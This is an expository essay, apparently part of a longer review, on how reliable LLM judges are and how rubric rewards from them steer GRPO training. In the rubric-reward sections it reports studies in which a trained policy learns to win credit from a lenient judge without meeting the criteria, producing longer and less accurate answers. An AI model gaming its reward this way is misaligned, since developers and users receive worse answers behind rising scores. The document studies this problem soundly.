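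People might also miss some of the changes that the judges missed if they graded one sentence at a time. The annotators saw both versions side by side, but the judges' verdicts came from grades for individual sentences. As with comparative judgement, it is easier to see which of two texts claims more than to place each on a scale. Comparing the judges with people who also graded individual sentences would have been fairer.

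The judges detected wider claims more often than stronger ones, with an average R of 0.383 for scope and 0.262 for strength. They were worst at detecting the removal of a hedge such as "may", which changed their verdicts only 21% of the time. R was higher for scope than for strength for all seven judges, though the difference was almost zero for Llama 4 Scout. Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that asking for accuracy affects the two kinds of overclaiming in opposite ways, but they acknowledge later that they did not measure this.

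The average of 0.319 is not a reliable estimate for essay scoring or for LLM judges in general. Overclaiming often depends on a single word, while a change in the quality of an essay's argument may span several paragraphs. All seven judges were also small or inexpensive models. The method should work for other qualities if people can agree on which small edits change them.

### Labels that a judge can match without reading

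Chen and colleagues suspected that some of the usual comparisons between judges and human preferences are too easy, which could explain why judges that miss so much still do well on them. They trained simple predictors on features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters, then used them to guess which of two responses was labelled as preferred in public datasets. On four such datasets, the predictors were right for 55% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

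The highest figure, 67.4%, was for human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of questions for comparing chatbots. Agreement with two-thirds of those votes therefore does not show that a judge can do more than recognise surface form. An early study reported agreement above 80% for GPT-4, which is better evidence, but that result should be compared with a baseline closer to 67% than to 50%.

Trying to remove a preference for longer responses can introduce a preference for shorter ones. Another set, RewardBench, limited the length of the preferred responses. Chen and colleagues found that always choosing the shorter response was then right for 59.7% of pairs.

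These results don't prove that the labels are wrong. A longer answer may be better because it explains more, and the people who voted in MT-Bench may have liked long answers. The predictors also learned patterns specific to each set and did much worse when Chen and colleagues tested them on another. But to show that a judge measures quality, a researcher has to show that it beats such a predictor.

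### A coefficient that describes the answers

Good labels are expensive, so some researchers measure reliability from the judge's verdicts alone. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how this can go wrong with KR-20, the form of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions and wrote a ten-item checklist for each question. Because he had decided which points each answer would include, he knew the correct verdict on every item. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, and 180 of its responses were complete enough to use. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts.

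Someone who took 0.52 as the judge's reliability would conclude that it was a poor instrument, but a perfect judge would have scored the same. KR-20 measures whether an answer that includes one point on the checklist tends to include the others. In these answers it hardly did, since the average correlation between items was only 0.098. Treating the ten items like ten raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives:

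10 × 0.098 / (1 + 9 × 0.098) ≈ 0.52

The coefficient is low because the answers Zhu built differed little in completeness. In simulations, he kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied how much the answers differed in completeness. KR-20 ranged from 0.01, when all the answers were equally likely to include any given point, to 0.68, when some were much more complete than others. The class of similar students in Mislevy and colleagues' example had a low coefficient for the same reason.

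The near-identical figures are partly a coincidence. If the judge's errors had been independent, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470. But the errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which made the items more consistent with one another and brought the coefficient back up. Clustered errors can therefore make a judge look more reliable than independent errors would.

Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones is much more informative than KR-20. The judge was too lenient, crediting answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked but missing 0.1% of the points they contained. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. A teacher could rewrite those five items, but could not have found them from KR-20.

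### Agreement that comes from a shared rubric

Using several judges lets researchers measure whether they agree. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score writing by 32 language models on 100 tasks. The judges' average scores put the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but the average correlation on individual pieces of writing was 0.72.

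Averaging explains this difference, as it did with Diederich's 53 readers. Averages can reliably show which model writes best, but a pupil who submits one essay can't rely on them.

Song and colleagues then varied how much of the rubric the judges shared, using work from two of the models. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the average correlation between judges was about 0.24. When all three used the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still wrote their own criteria, the correlation rose to about 0.62. Giving them the complete rubric made little further difference.

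Song and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the usual agreement is an illusion, produced by the rubric and by a shared preference for polished text. But judges who write their own rubrics may be measuring different qualities, like the two committees that saw only the research or only the teaching. Shared headings direct them to the same qualities, so some increase in agreement is desirable. Song and colleagues had no human scores, so they can't tell how much of the increase came from measuring the same construct and how much from a shared bias.

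One example from Song and colleagues shows judges agreeing on a high score despite a serious mistake. A model had written an investment pitch for a tutoring company in China, although the government had banned the company's business in 2021. Gemini gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3, praising its professional style. The researchers then had the judges recall relevant knowledge and write a rubric before scoring. Claude's score dropped to 6.5 and GPT gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9. The judges agreed less because two of them now took the ban or other flaws into account.

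This procedure reduced the correlation between judges by 0.14 for one model's work and 0.22 for the other's. One example can't show that the lower agreement usually meant better judgement. The judges may also have disagreed because they wrote different rubrics, some worse than the original.

Comparison with human scores can separate these explanations, and the answer seems to depend on the criterion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five LLM judges with three people on the same items. For task quality, the average correlation between a model and a person was 0.418, or 88% of the correlation between two people. On two more subjective rubrics, the figure was only 58% and 66%. The same models did much better on one criterion than on the others, so they were not simply bad judges.

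Even the 88% leaves more room for improvement than it appears to. Two people's scores correlated at 0.474, so the scores of a judge that perfectly captured what people's scores have in common would correlate with each person's at √0.474, or about 0.69.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that rewriting a rubric to be clearer can raise agreement between models without raising their agreement with people. But it also describes CalibratedRubric, which removes the items that judges score inconsistently. This method improved agreement with human labels on one benchmark. Deleting disputed criteria can therefore help when the dispute comes from bad wording, though researchers need human labels to check whether it did.

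### Whether consistency has to come first

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, complain that researchers have studied the reliability of LLM judges more than their validity. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, defend starting with reliability because they think a comparison with human scores means little until the judge has been shown to measure consistently.

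A small change to the instructions illustrates their argument. Suppose a judge's scores correlate well with human scores, but adding a typing error to its prompt changes many of them. The correlation then applies to one wording of the prompt, and a user who words the instructions slightly differently can't rely on it. The limit that reliability places on validity also supports their argument.

Choi and colleagues tested seven models as judges of summaries, conversations, answers to questions and images. Each judge scored the same items with the original prompt and with three trivial variations, which introduced typing errors, line breaks or synonyms. A statistical model then estimated the quality of each item and how precisely the judge had measured it. To pass, a judge had to behave similarly under all four prompts and reach a reliability of at least 0.7. None of the seven passed on every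 criterion. Checking consistency first has a practical benefit, because more detailed instructions often made the judges less sensitive to the prompt's wording.

The requirement of 0.7 is harder to defend. Choi and colleagues take a low value as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that this coefficient, like KR-20, also depends on how much the items differ. Choi and colleagues' own results give his objection some support. All seven models had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 when they judged whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, but 0.83 or more when they scored the relevance of summaries. If nearly all the replies were understandable, even a perfect judge would have found little difference between them. The yes-or-no scale for this criterion may also have lowered the coefficient.

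High reliability did not guarantee agreement with people either. When the models scored images, their reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but their scores had almost no correlation with human scores. These judges were so sensitive to prompt wording that they would have failed Choi and colleagues' full test. The judges were generally steadier on the text tasks, but the correlations with human scores were still only 0.2 to 0.5.

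A low correlation may also arise because the model and the human raters were given different tasks. Chehbouni and colleagues examined how researchers use SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings that Choi and colleagues also used. The original raters looked at five summaries together and scored their fluency from 1 to 5. Later studies had LLM judges score one summary at a time or compare two. These studies used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and some gave the judges a different definition of fluency or none.

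Consistency checks are still worth doing first because they take little effort and need no human scores. They can catch a judge whose scores change because of a typing error, and the reliability requirement would also catch one that gives everything the same score. But failing the check isn't always a reason to discard a judge. If its scores vary with the wording but contain useful information, averaging over several prompts may make them consistent enough, just as averaging over several raters does.

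A program that scored essays only by length would pass both parts of the test. Rewording its instructions would not change its scores, and it would separate long essays from short ones very precisely. Comparing its scores with human scores would reveal the problem only if the human raters didn't also favour long essays. A more direct test would be to pad an essay without improving it and see whether its score rises. But researchers would first have to agree on what counts as padding, and Chen and colleagues' annotators could not agree on that even for single sentences.

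## Rubric rewards: whether a more consistent grader trains a better model

A judge that favours long essays gives some pupils more credit than they deserve when it marks an examination, but their essays stay the same. If developers train a language model on that judge's scores, the model starts to write longer answers.

Developers accept this risk because they have no better way to grade many tasks. A program can check the final answer to a math problem or run code against tests, but it can't check a reply to someone who is worried about a rash. For such questions, developers supply a rubric and have an LLM judge apply it. The judge's verdicts become a rubric reward, a number that the model is trained to increase.

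### From verdicts to a reward

The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes several answers to one question, often eight. The judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion in that question's rubric. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, combine the verdicts with a typical formula:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

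Suppose the rubric for a question about tiredness gives 5 points for naming iron deficiency, 3 for suggesting a blood test and 2 for mentioning the side effects of iron tablets. It also includes a pitfall that subtracts 4 points for recommending a dangerous dose. An answer that names the deficiency and the side effects but recommends the dangerous dose gets (5 + 2 − 4)/10, or 0.3. Without that recommendation, it would get 0.7.

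An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compares each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

GRPO makes the policy more likely to write answers with a positive advantage and less likely to write those with a negative one. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, six of the eight answers get a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0. The average is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.263, so the advantage is +0.47 for each answer with 0.8, −0.28 for the one with 0.6 and −2.56 for the one with 0. In a weaker group, the answer with 0.6 might have had a positive advantage.

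GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, so a judge's severity cancels out, as it does in comparative judgement. If a judge takes 0.2 off every answer's score, the advantages don't change. For the same reason, a criterion has no effect if all eight answers meet it or all eight fail it.

### Eight answers with the same reward

Suppose a judge scores all eight answers 0.7 every time it grades them. It is perfectly repeatable, but every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question, even if one answer is excellent and another is dangerous. Like a judge that passes every text, this judge has high invariance (S) and zero sensitivity (R).

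A much less consistent judge can still improve the policy. Suppose four of the eight answers are good, and the judge passes a good answer 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. It repeats its verdict on the same answer only 58% of the time. Given one good and one bad answer, it favours the good one 49% of the time and the bad one 9% of the time, and scores them equally the other 42%. Over thousands of questions, training on these verdicts moves the policy towards good answers.

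The policy still needs more questions to learn the same behavior when the grader is noisy. But random errors tend to cancel out over many questions, as they do over many raters, while a consistent bias toward long answers pushes the policy toward them every time.

### Ratings, verdicts and critiques

Zhang and colleagues changed how a judge gives its verdicts and measured the effect on the judging and the trained models. They trained two small policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on medical and scientific questions. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the larger GPT-OSS-20B. These combinations made eight settings, and two tests per subject gave 16 comparisons. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the tests using rubrics.

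The study measured repeatability by having the judge assess the same answers five times. It measured accuracy by comparing the judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models, so "accuracy" here means agreement with other models, not with people.

Their standard judge considered one criterion at a time, wrote a critique, and then answered true or false. The table shows what happened when they changed one part of this procedure.

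| Change to the standard judge | Repeatability | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | Higher in 7 of 8 settings | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons |
| Verdict with no critique | Highest of the three critique formats | Best of the three in 3 of 16 |
| Verdict first, then critique | Lower than with no critique | Best of the three in 12 of 16 |
| All criteria in one call | Lower in 7 of 8 settings | Better in 6 of 16 |

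With ratings, the smaller judge was more accurate in three of four settings, but the larger judge was less accurate in all four. Yet ratings helped training most with the larger judge, producing the better model in seven of eight comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ratings help because they separate answers that a true-or-false judge scores the same. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings, and in seven they reduced the share of groups in which every answer got the same reward.

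But ten wins out of 16 is weak evidence for this. If neither format were better and the comparisons were independent, ratings would still win at least ten about 23% of the time. Several of the differences were also smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, switching the larger judge from true-or-false verdicts to ratings raised the smaller policy's score from 0.158 to 0.164, but the scores with true-or-false verdicts had a standard deviation of 0.014.

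The way repeatability is calculated favours ratings over true-or-false verdicts, because two ratings one point apart count as 0.90 agreement. Suppose a judge can't decide whether an answer meets a criterion. Its five ratings might be 4, 5, 6, 5 and 4, which gives an agreement of 0.90. If it had to choose between true and false, it might answer true twice and false three times, which gives an agreement of only 0.40.

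The critique results are a more direct test, since all three formats used true-or-false verdicts. Leaving out the critique made the judge's verdicts the most repeatable but produced the best model in only three comparisons, one of them a tie. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it, which could explain why giving the verdict first works better. But that doesn't explain why a critique written after the verdict helps at all.

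Ties don't fully explain the results either. In one medical setting, 39% of groups had identical rewards when the judge gave only verdicts, compared with 6% when it wrote a critique first. The resulting models still scored almost the same, with 0.262 against 0.261 on HealthBench and 0.323 against 0.321 on the other test. The policy apparently learned enough from the groups whose rewards differed.

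Assessing all the criteria in one call usually made the judge less repeatable, and the trained models were worse in ten of the 16 comparisons. The single call also made the judge less accurate in seven of the eight settings. With the smaller judge on scientific questions, it raised the share of groups with identical rewards from about 5% to 25% for one policy and from 3% to 34% for the other. Any of these changes could have harmed training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeatability.

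### A more accurate judge that trained a worse model

If repeatability doesn't predict which judge trains best, accuracy might. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested judges of several sizes on scientific questions. Most were probes, simple classifiers that predict the verdict from a language model's internal activations so that the model doesn't have to write it out. The probes learned from labels produced by GPT-4o.

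Xie and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying met and unmet criteria. They then trained the same four-billion-parameter policy with each judge. The policy's rubric score before training was 0.232.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o (macro-F1) | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
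| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

All five judges improved the policy a great deal, but accuracy did not determine which judge trained the best one. The most accurate judge trained the worst policy, and the least accurate, which wrote out its verdicts, trained the second best.

Xie and colleagues think the larger probes may have given too many answers a reward near the maximum, leaving little difference within each group. Standard GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Eight rewards between 0.97 and 0.99 can produce the same advantages as eight between 0.1 and 0.9, so tiny differences that may be noise get as much weight as large ones.

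These accuracy figures come from a fixed set of answers, half reference answers and half from an untrained model. A judge can do well on that set but badly on the more similar answers that a policy writes after some training. For their main training run, Xie and colleagues refitted the 1.7-billion-parameter probe on a different, smaller set of labels, so its accuracy in that run may not have been exactly 0.835.

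GPT-4o both labelled the examples for the probes and scored the trained policies. If it has a bias, a probe could learn that bias and pass it on to the policy, raising the policy's final score. Members of the research team checked the main result by comparing answers without knowing which policy wrote them. They preferred the policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe to the untrained one on 72 of 100 questions. This supports the claim that training helped, but the comparison did not test the ranking of the five judges.

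### Criteria that nearly every answer fails

Raw agreement can also be high because many criteria are easy to judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared possible training judges with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On medical criteria, GPT-OSS-120B matched the panel's majority verdict 92.1% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 82.9% and Qwen3-30B-A3B 61.9%.

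The untrained policy met only about 29% of the medical rubrics by weight. A judge that failed every answer on every criterion would therefore have matched the panel roughly 71% of the time, more often than Qwen3-30B-A3B did. But it would have given every answer the same reward. Its verdicts would contain no information, and its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero.

For example, suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and all eight answers to a question plainly fail seven of them. The judge scores those seven correctly and the other three at random. It agrees with the correct verdicts 85% of the time, but the seven criteria on which the answers don't differ have no effect on GRPO training, so the policy learns only from the random verdicts. Researchers would learn more by measuring agreement only on the criteria that separate answers to the same question.

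Deleting the seven criteria altogether could be a mistake, because the policy may later learn to meet them. If one answer in 100 meets a hard criterion, about 8% of groups of eight will contain at least one such answer. That answer would score higher on the criterion than those that miss it, and GRPO learns from such differences within a group.

When few answers meet a criterion, the judge's accuracy matters much more than its rate of agreement suggests. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 answers meet the criterion, and the judge credits all of them but also credits 5% of the rest. It is right about 95% of the time, but it credits about 50 answers that don't meet the criterion, so about 83% of its credits are mistakes.

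### Dropping the answers on which judges disagree

The best case for agreement between judges comes from using it to decide which rewards to ignore. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter policy with two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave every answer a single rating. Training on the average of the two ratings produced a HealthBench score of 0.307, between the scores from training with Gemini alone (0.296) and DeepSeek alone (0.338).

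They then dropped the answers whose two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale's range, about 5% of all answers. To drop an answer, they replaced its reward with the average reward of the remaining answers in its group, so its advantage became zero. The policy's score rose from 0.307 to 0.347.

Removing so few answers produced a large gain, plausibly because the judges' average score is a poor training signal when they disagree. If one judge gives an answer 9 out of 10 and the other gives it 2, the average of 5.5 matches neither opinion, but GRPO would still use it to push the policy towards or away from the answer.

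Other results from the same study make the size of the gain less certain. On a smaller set of HealthBench questions, Liu and colleagues varied how large a difference they would tolerate:

| Share of answers dropped | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.314 |
| 2% | 0.273 |
| 5% | 0.330 |
| 9% | 0.301 |
| 14% | 0.251 |

Dropping too many answers could remove useful training, as Liu and colleagues argue. It's much harder to see why dropping 2% would do harm when dropping 5% helps. Variation between training runs could easily produce this pattern, and the published confidence intervals don't account for that variation because they come from resampling the test questions.

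Liu and colleagues got their best score, 0.364, by pairing DeepSeek with GPT-4o-mini as judges, dropping cases where the two disagreed, and giving each judge more weight when its rating was more certain. With the same filter but plain whole-number ratings, the pair trained a policy that scored only 0.295, well below the score from using either judge alone. The study's cleanest test of filtering used GPT-4o-mini alone for the reward and the second judge only to identify disagreements. In that test, filtering barely raised the score, from 0.339 to 0.342.

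HealthBench is a rubric test scored by GPT-4o-mini, so a policy could raise its score by learning what rubric judges reward. Liu and colleagues had a second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, rescore the same answers. Their best policy still came first, at 35.5%, but the filtered Gemini and DeepSeek policy fell to 32.2%, below the 33.2% of the policy trained with DeepSeek alone. Liu and colleagues did not report a second score for the unfiltered average, so this check doesn't cover the rise from 0.307 to 0.347.

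GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, provides a partial check because it needs no rubric. Liu and colleagues used half the questions to choose settings and the other 99 for the test. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, filtering raised accuracy from 0.372 to 0.412, or about four more correct answers, averaged over five training runs. But the best single judge reached 0.406, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

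Whether it makes sense to drop a case the judges disagree on also depends on why they disagree. In four further training runs, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of the cases that the filter removed, as one would expect from a lenient judge paired with a strict one. If the difference were constant, filtering would be the wrong remedy. Suppose one judge rates every answer 1.3 points higher than the other on a scale from 1 to 5. A 30% threshold would drop every answer, even though the judges agree completely about which answers are better and GRPO would cancel the leniency anyway.

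In practice, the difference varied. In one case, the rubric required an answer to name both a hormone and the process it controls, but the answer named only the hormone. GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.00 out of 5 and DeepSeek gave it 2.63. GRPO's subtraction doesn't correct GPT-4o-mini's leniency about the missing process when other answers in the group name the process. Filtering prevents the mistake from affecting training, but a reward from DeepSeek alone would have taught the policy to include the process.

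### When the rubric score rises and the answers get worse

If two judges make the same mistake, filtering will not remove it. To study how such mistakes affect a policy during training, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter policy with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as its judge, then had their panel check which credits the policy had earned.

At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit the policy with meeting and measured the share, by weight, for which all three panel members rejected the credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The policy was increasingly learning to earn credit from the judge without meeting the criteria. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects and did not trend upwards.

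HealthBench scores showed the same difference. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277 even though the judge's rewards were still rising. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score ended at 0.316. A judge that agrees better with strong models can therefore train a considerably better policy, which is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the results with Xie and colleagues' probes.

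The two judges nevertheless made similar kinds of mistake. Both often gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, or treated something the answer only implied as if it were stated. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but in almost the same proportions. Requiring the two judges to agree would therefore not remove all the undeserved credits.

Even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly could reward worse answers, because a rubric usually covers only part of what makes an answer good. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the fully trained policy's answers with the original, untrained policy's answers to the same medical questions. The policy had been trained with the more accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but the same three models preferred the original policy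 on 78.4% when they judged without them.

These percentages count how often each policy won and don't measure the margin. Mahmoud and colleagues also break down the results for 432 of the 500 questions, leaving out ties. On 304 of them, or 70%, the panel preferred the trained policy when judging with the rubric and the original policy when judging without it.

When the panel judged without the rubrics, it rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Their average length had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. In terms of the two-component example, training raised A, the part the rubric covered, while B fell.

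Even without rubrics, the panel rated completeness, accuracy, conciseness, relevance and safety before giving an overall score. Its instructions were to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. This rule is sensible, but it may have made the original policy's shorter answers more likely to win. Mahmoud and colleagues did not have people make the same comparison, so the result shows that two ways of using the same models conflict, but only suggests which one people would endorse.

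The conflict was smaller on HealthBench, where the physicians' rubrics put more weight on avoiding faults. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained policy on 68% of questions when it used those rubrics and the original on 57% when it didn't. Adding penalties to a rubric may therefore help, but HealthBench also has different questions, and nobody in this study trained a policy on the more balanced rubrics.

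A direct penalty for length also helped in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A policy trained with GPT-4o-mini alone gave answers averaging 3,869 characters and scored 0.296 on the smaller HealthBench set. With the penalty, the average length fell to 1,815 characters and the score rose to 0.314.

### Disagreement between people

Developers also train models on human preferences. People compare two answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, often with the Bradley–Terry formula from comparative judgement. When two people choose differently, a developer can keep both choices or drop the comparison, and the better option depends on why the people disagree.

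Suppose one answer in each pair is better, and each person independently picks it 70% of the time. Two people will then both be right on 49% of pairs and both be wrong on 9%. If the developer keeps only the pairs on which they agree, 84% of the remaining labels are right, compared with 70% for a single person's labels, but this discards 42% of the data.

Now suppose that one answer is brief and the other detailed, and that 60% of people prefer brief answers while 40% prefer detailed ones, with neither group mistaken. If the developer keeps only the cases where two people agree, the share of the data favoring detailed answers falls from 40% to 16/(36 + 16), or 31%. If three people must all agree, it falls to 23%.

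In the Bradley–Terry model, keeping only the cases where two raters agree doubles the estimated difference in quality between the two answers, from 0.41 to 0.81. A reward model trained on those cases then overstates a modest majority preference.

Agreement rates hardly distinguish these two situations, since two people make the same choice 58% of the time in the first and 52% in the second. To tell the situations apart, the developer would have to ask the same people again and see whether they repeat their choices, as with Diederich's essay readers.

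Even if the minority's choices stay in the data, a single reward model trained on a 60:40 split will still give brief answers the higher reward, and a policy trained to maximise that reward will write brief answers for everyone. The developer needs another way to use the minority's choices, such as training separate reward models for the two groups or having the policy ask how much detail the user wants.

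Some disagreements arise because the two answers are about equally good. In the check by Xie and colleagues, people could not choose between the two policies' answers on 13 of the 100 questions. GPT-4o's scores for the two answers differed by less than 0.20 on 11 of those 13. Dropping such pairs does little harm, since the policy has little to learn from choosing one answer over the other.

In other cases, a lone dissenter may be right, as can happen in essay marking. Liu and colleagues warn that their filter could remove an answer because only one judge spotted a safety problem.

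The filter removed answers that models, not people, disagreed about, but one of those answers involved a question of values: whether anyone should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to say that nobody should, but the answer argued that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek gave it 1.96.

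People might reasonably disagree about the child's case, but the rubric accepted only one position, so GPT-4o-mini was wrong about whether the answer met that criterion. Because the filter dropped the answer, the policy was neither rewarded nor penalised for it. A developer who stands by the rubric should correct the lenient verdict. If the developer thinks both positions are defensible, the rubric needs to change, because even two judges who applied it perfectly would always penalise one of those positions.
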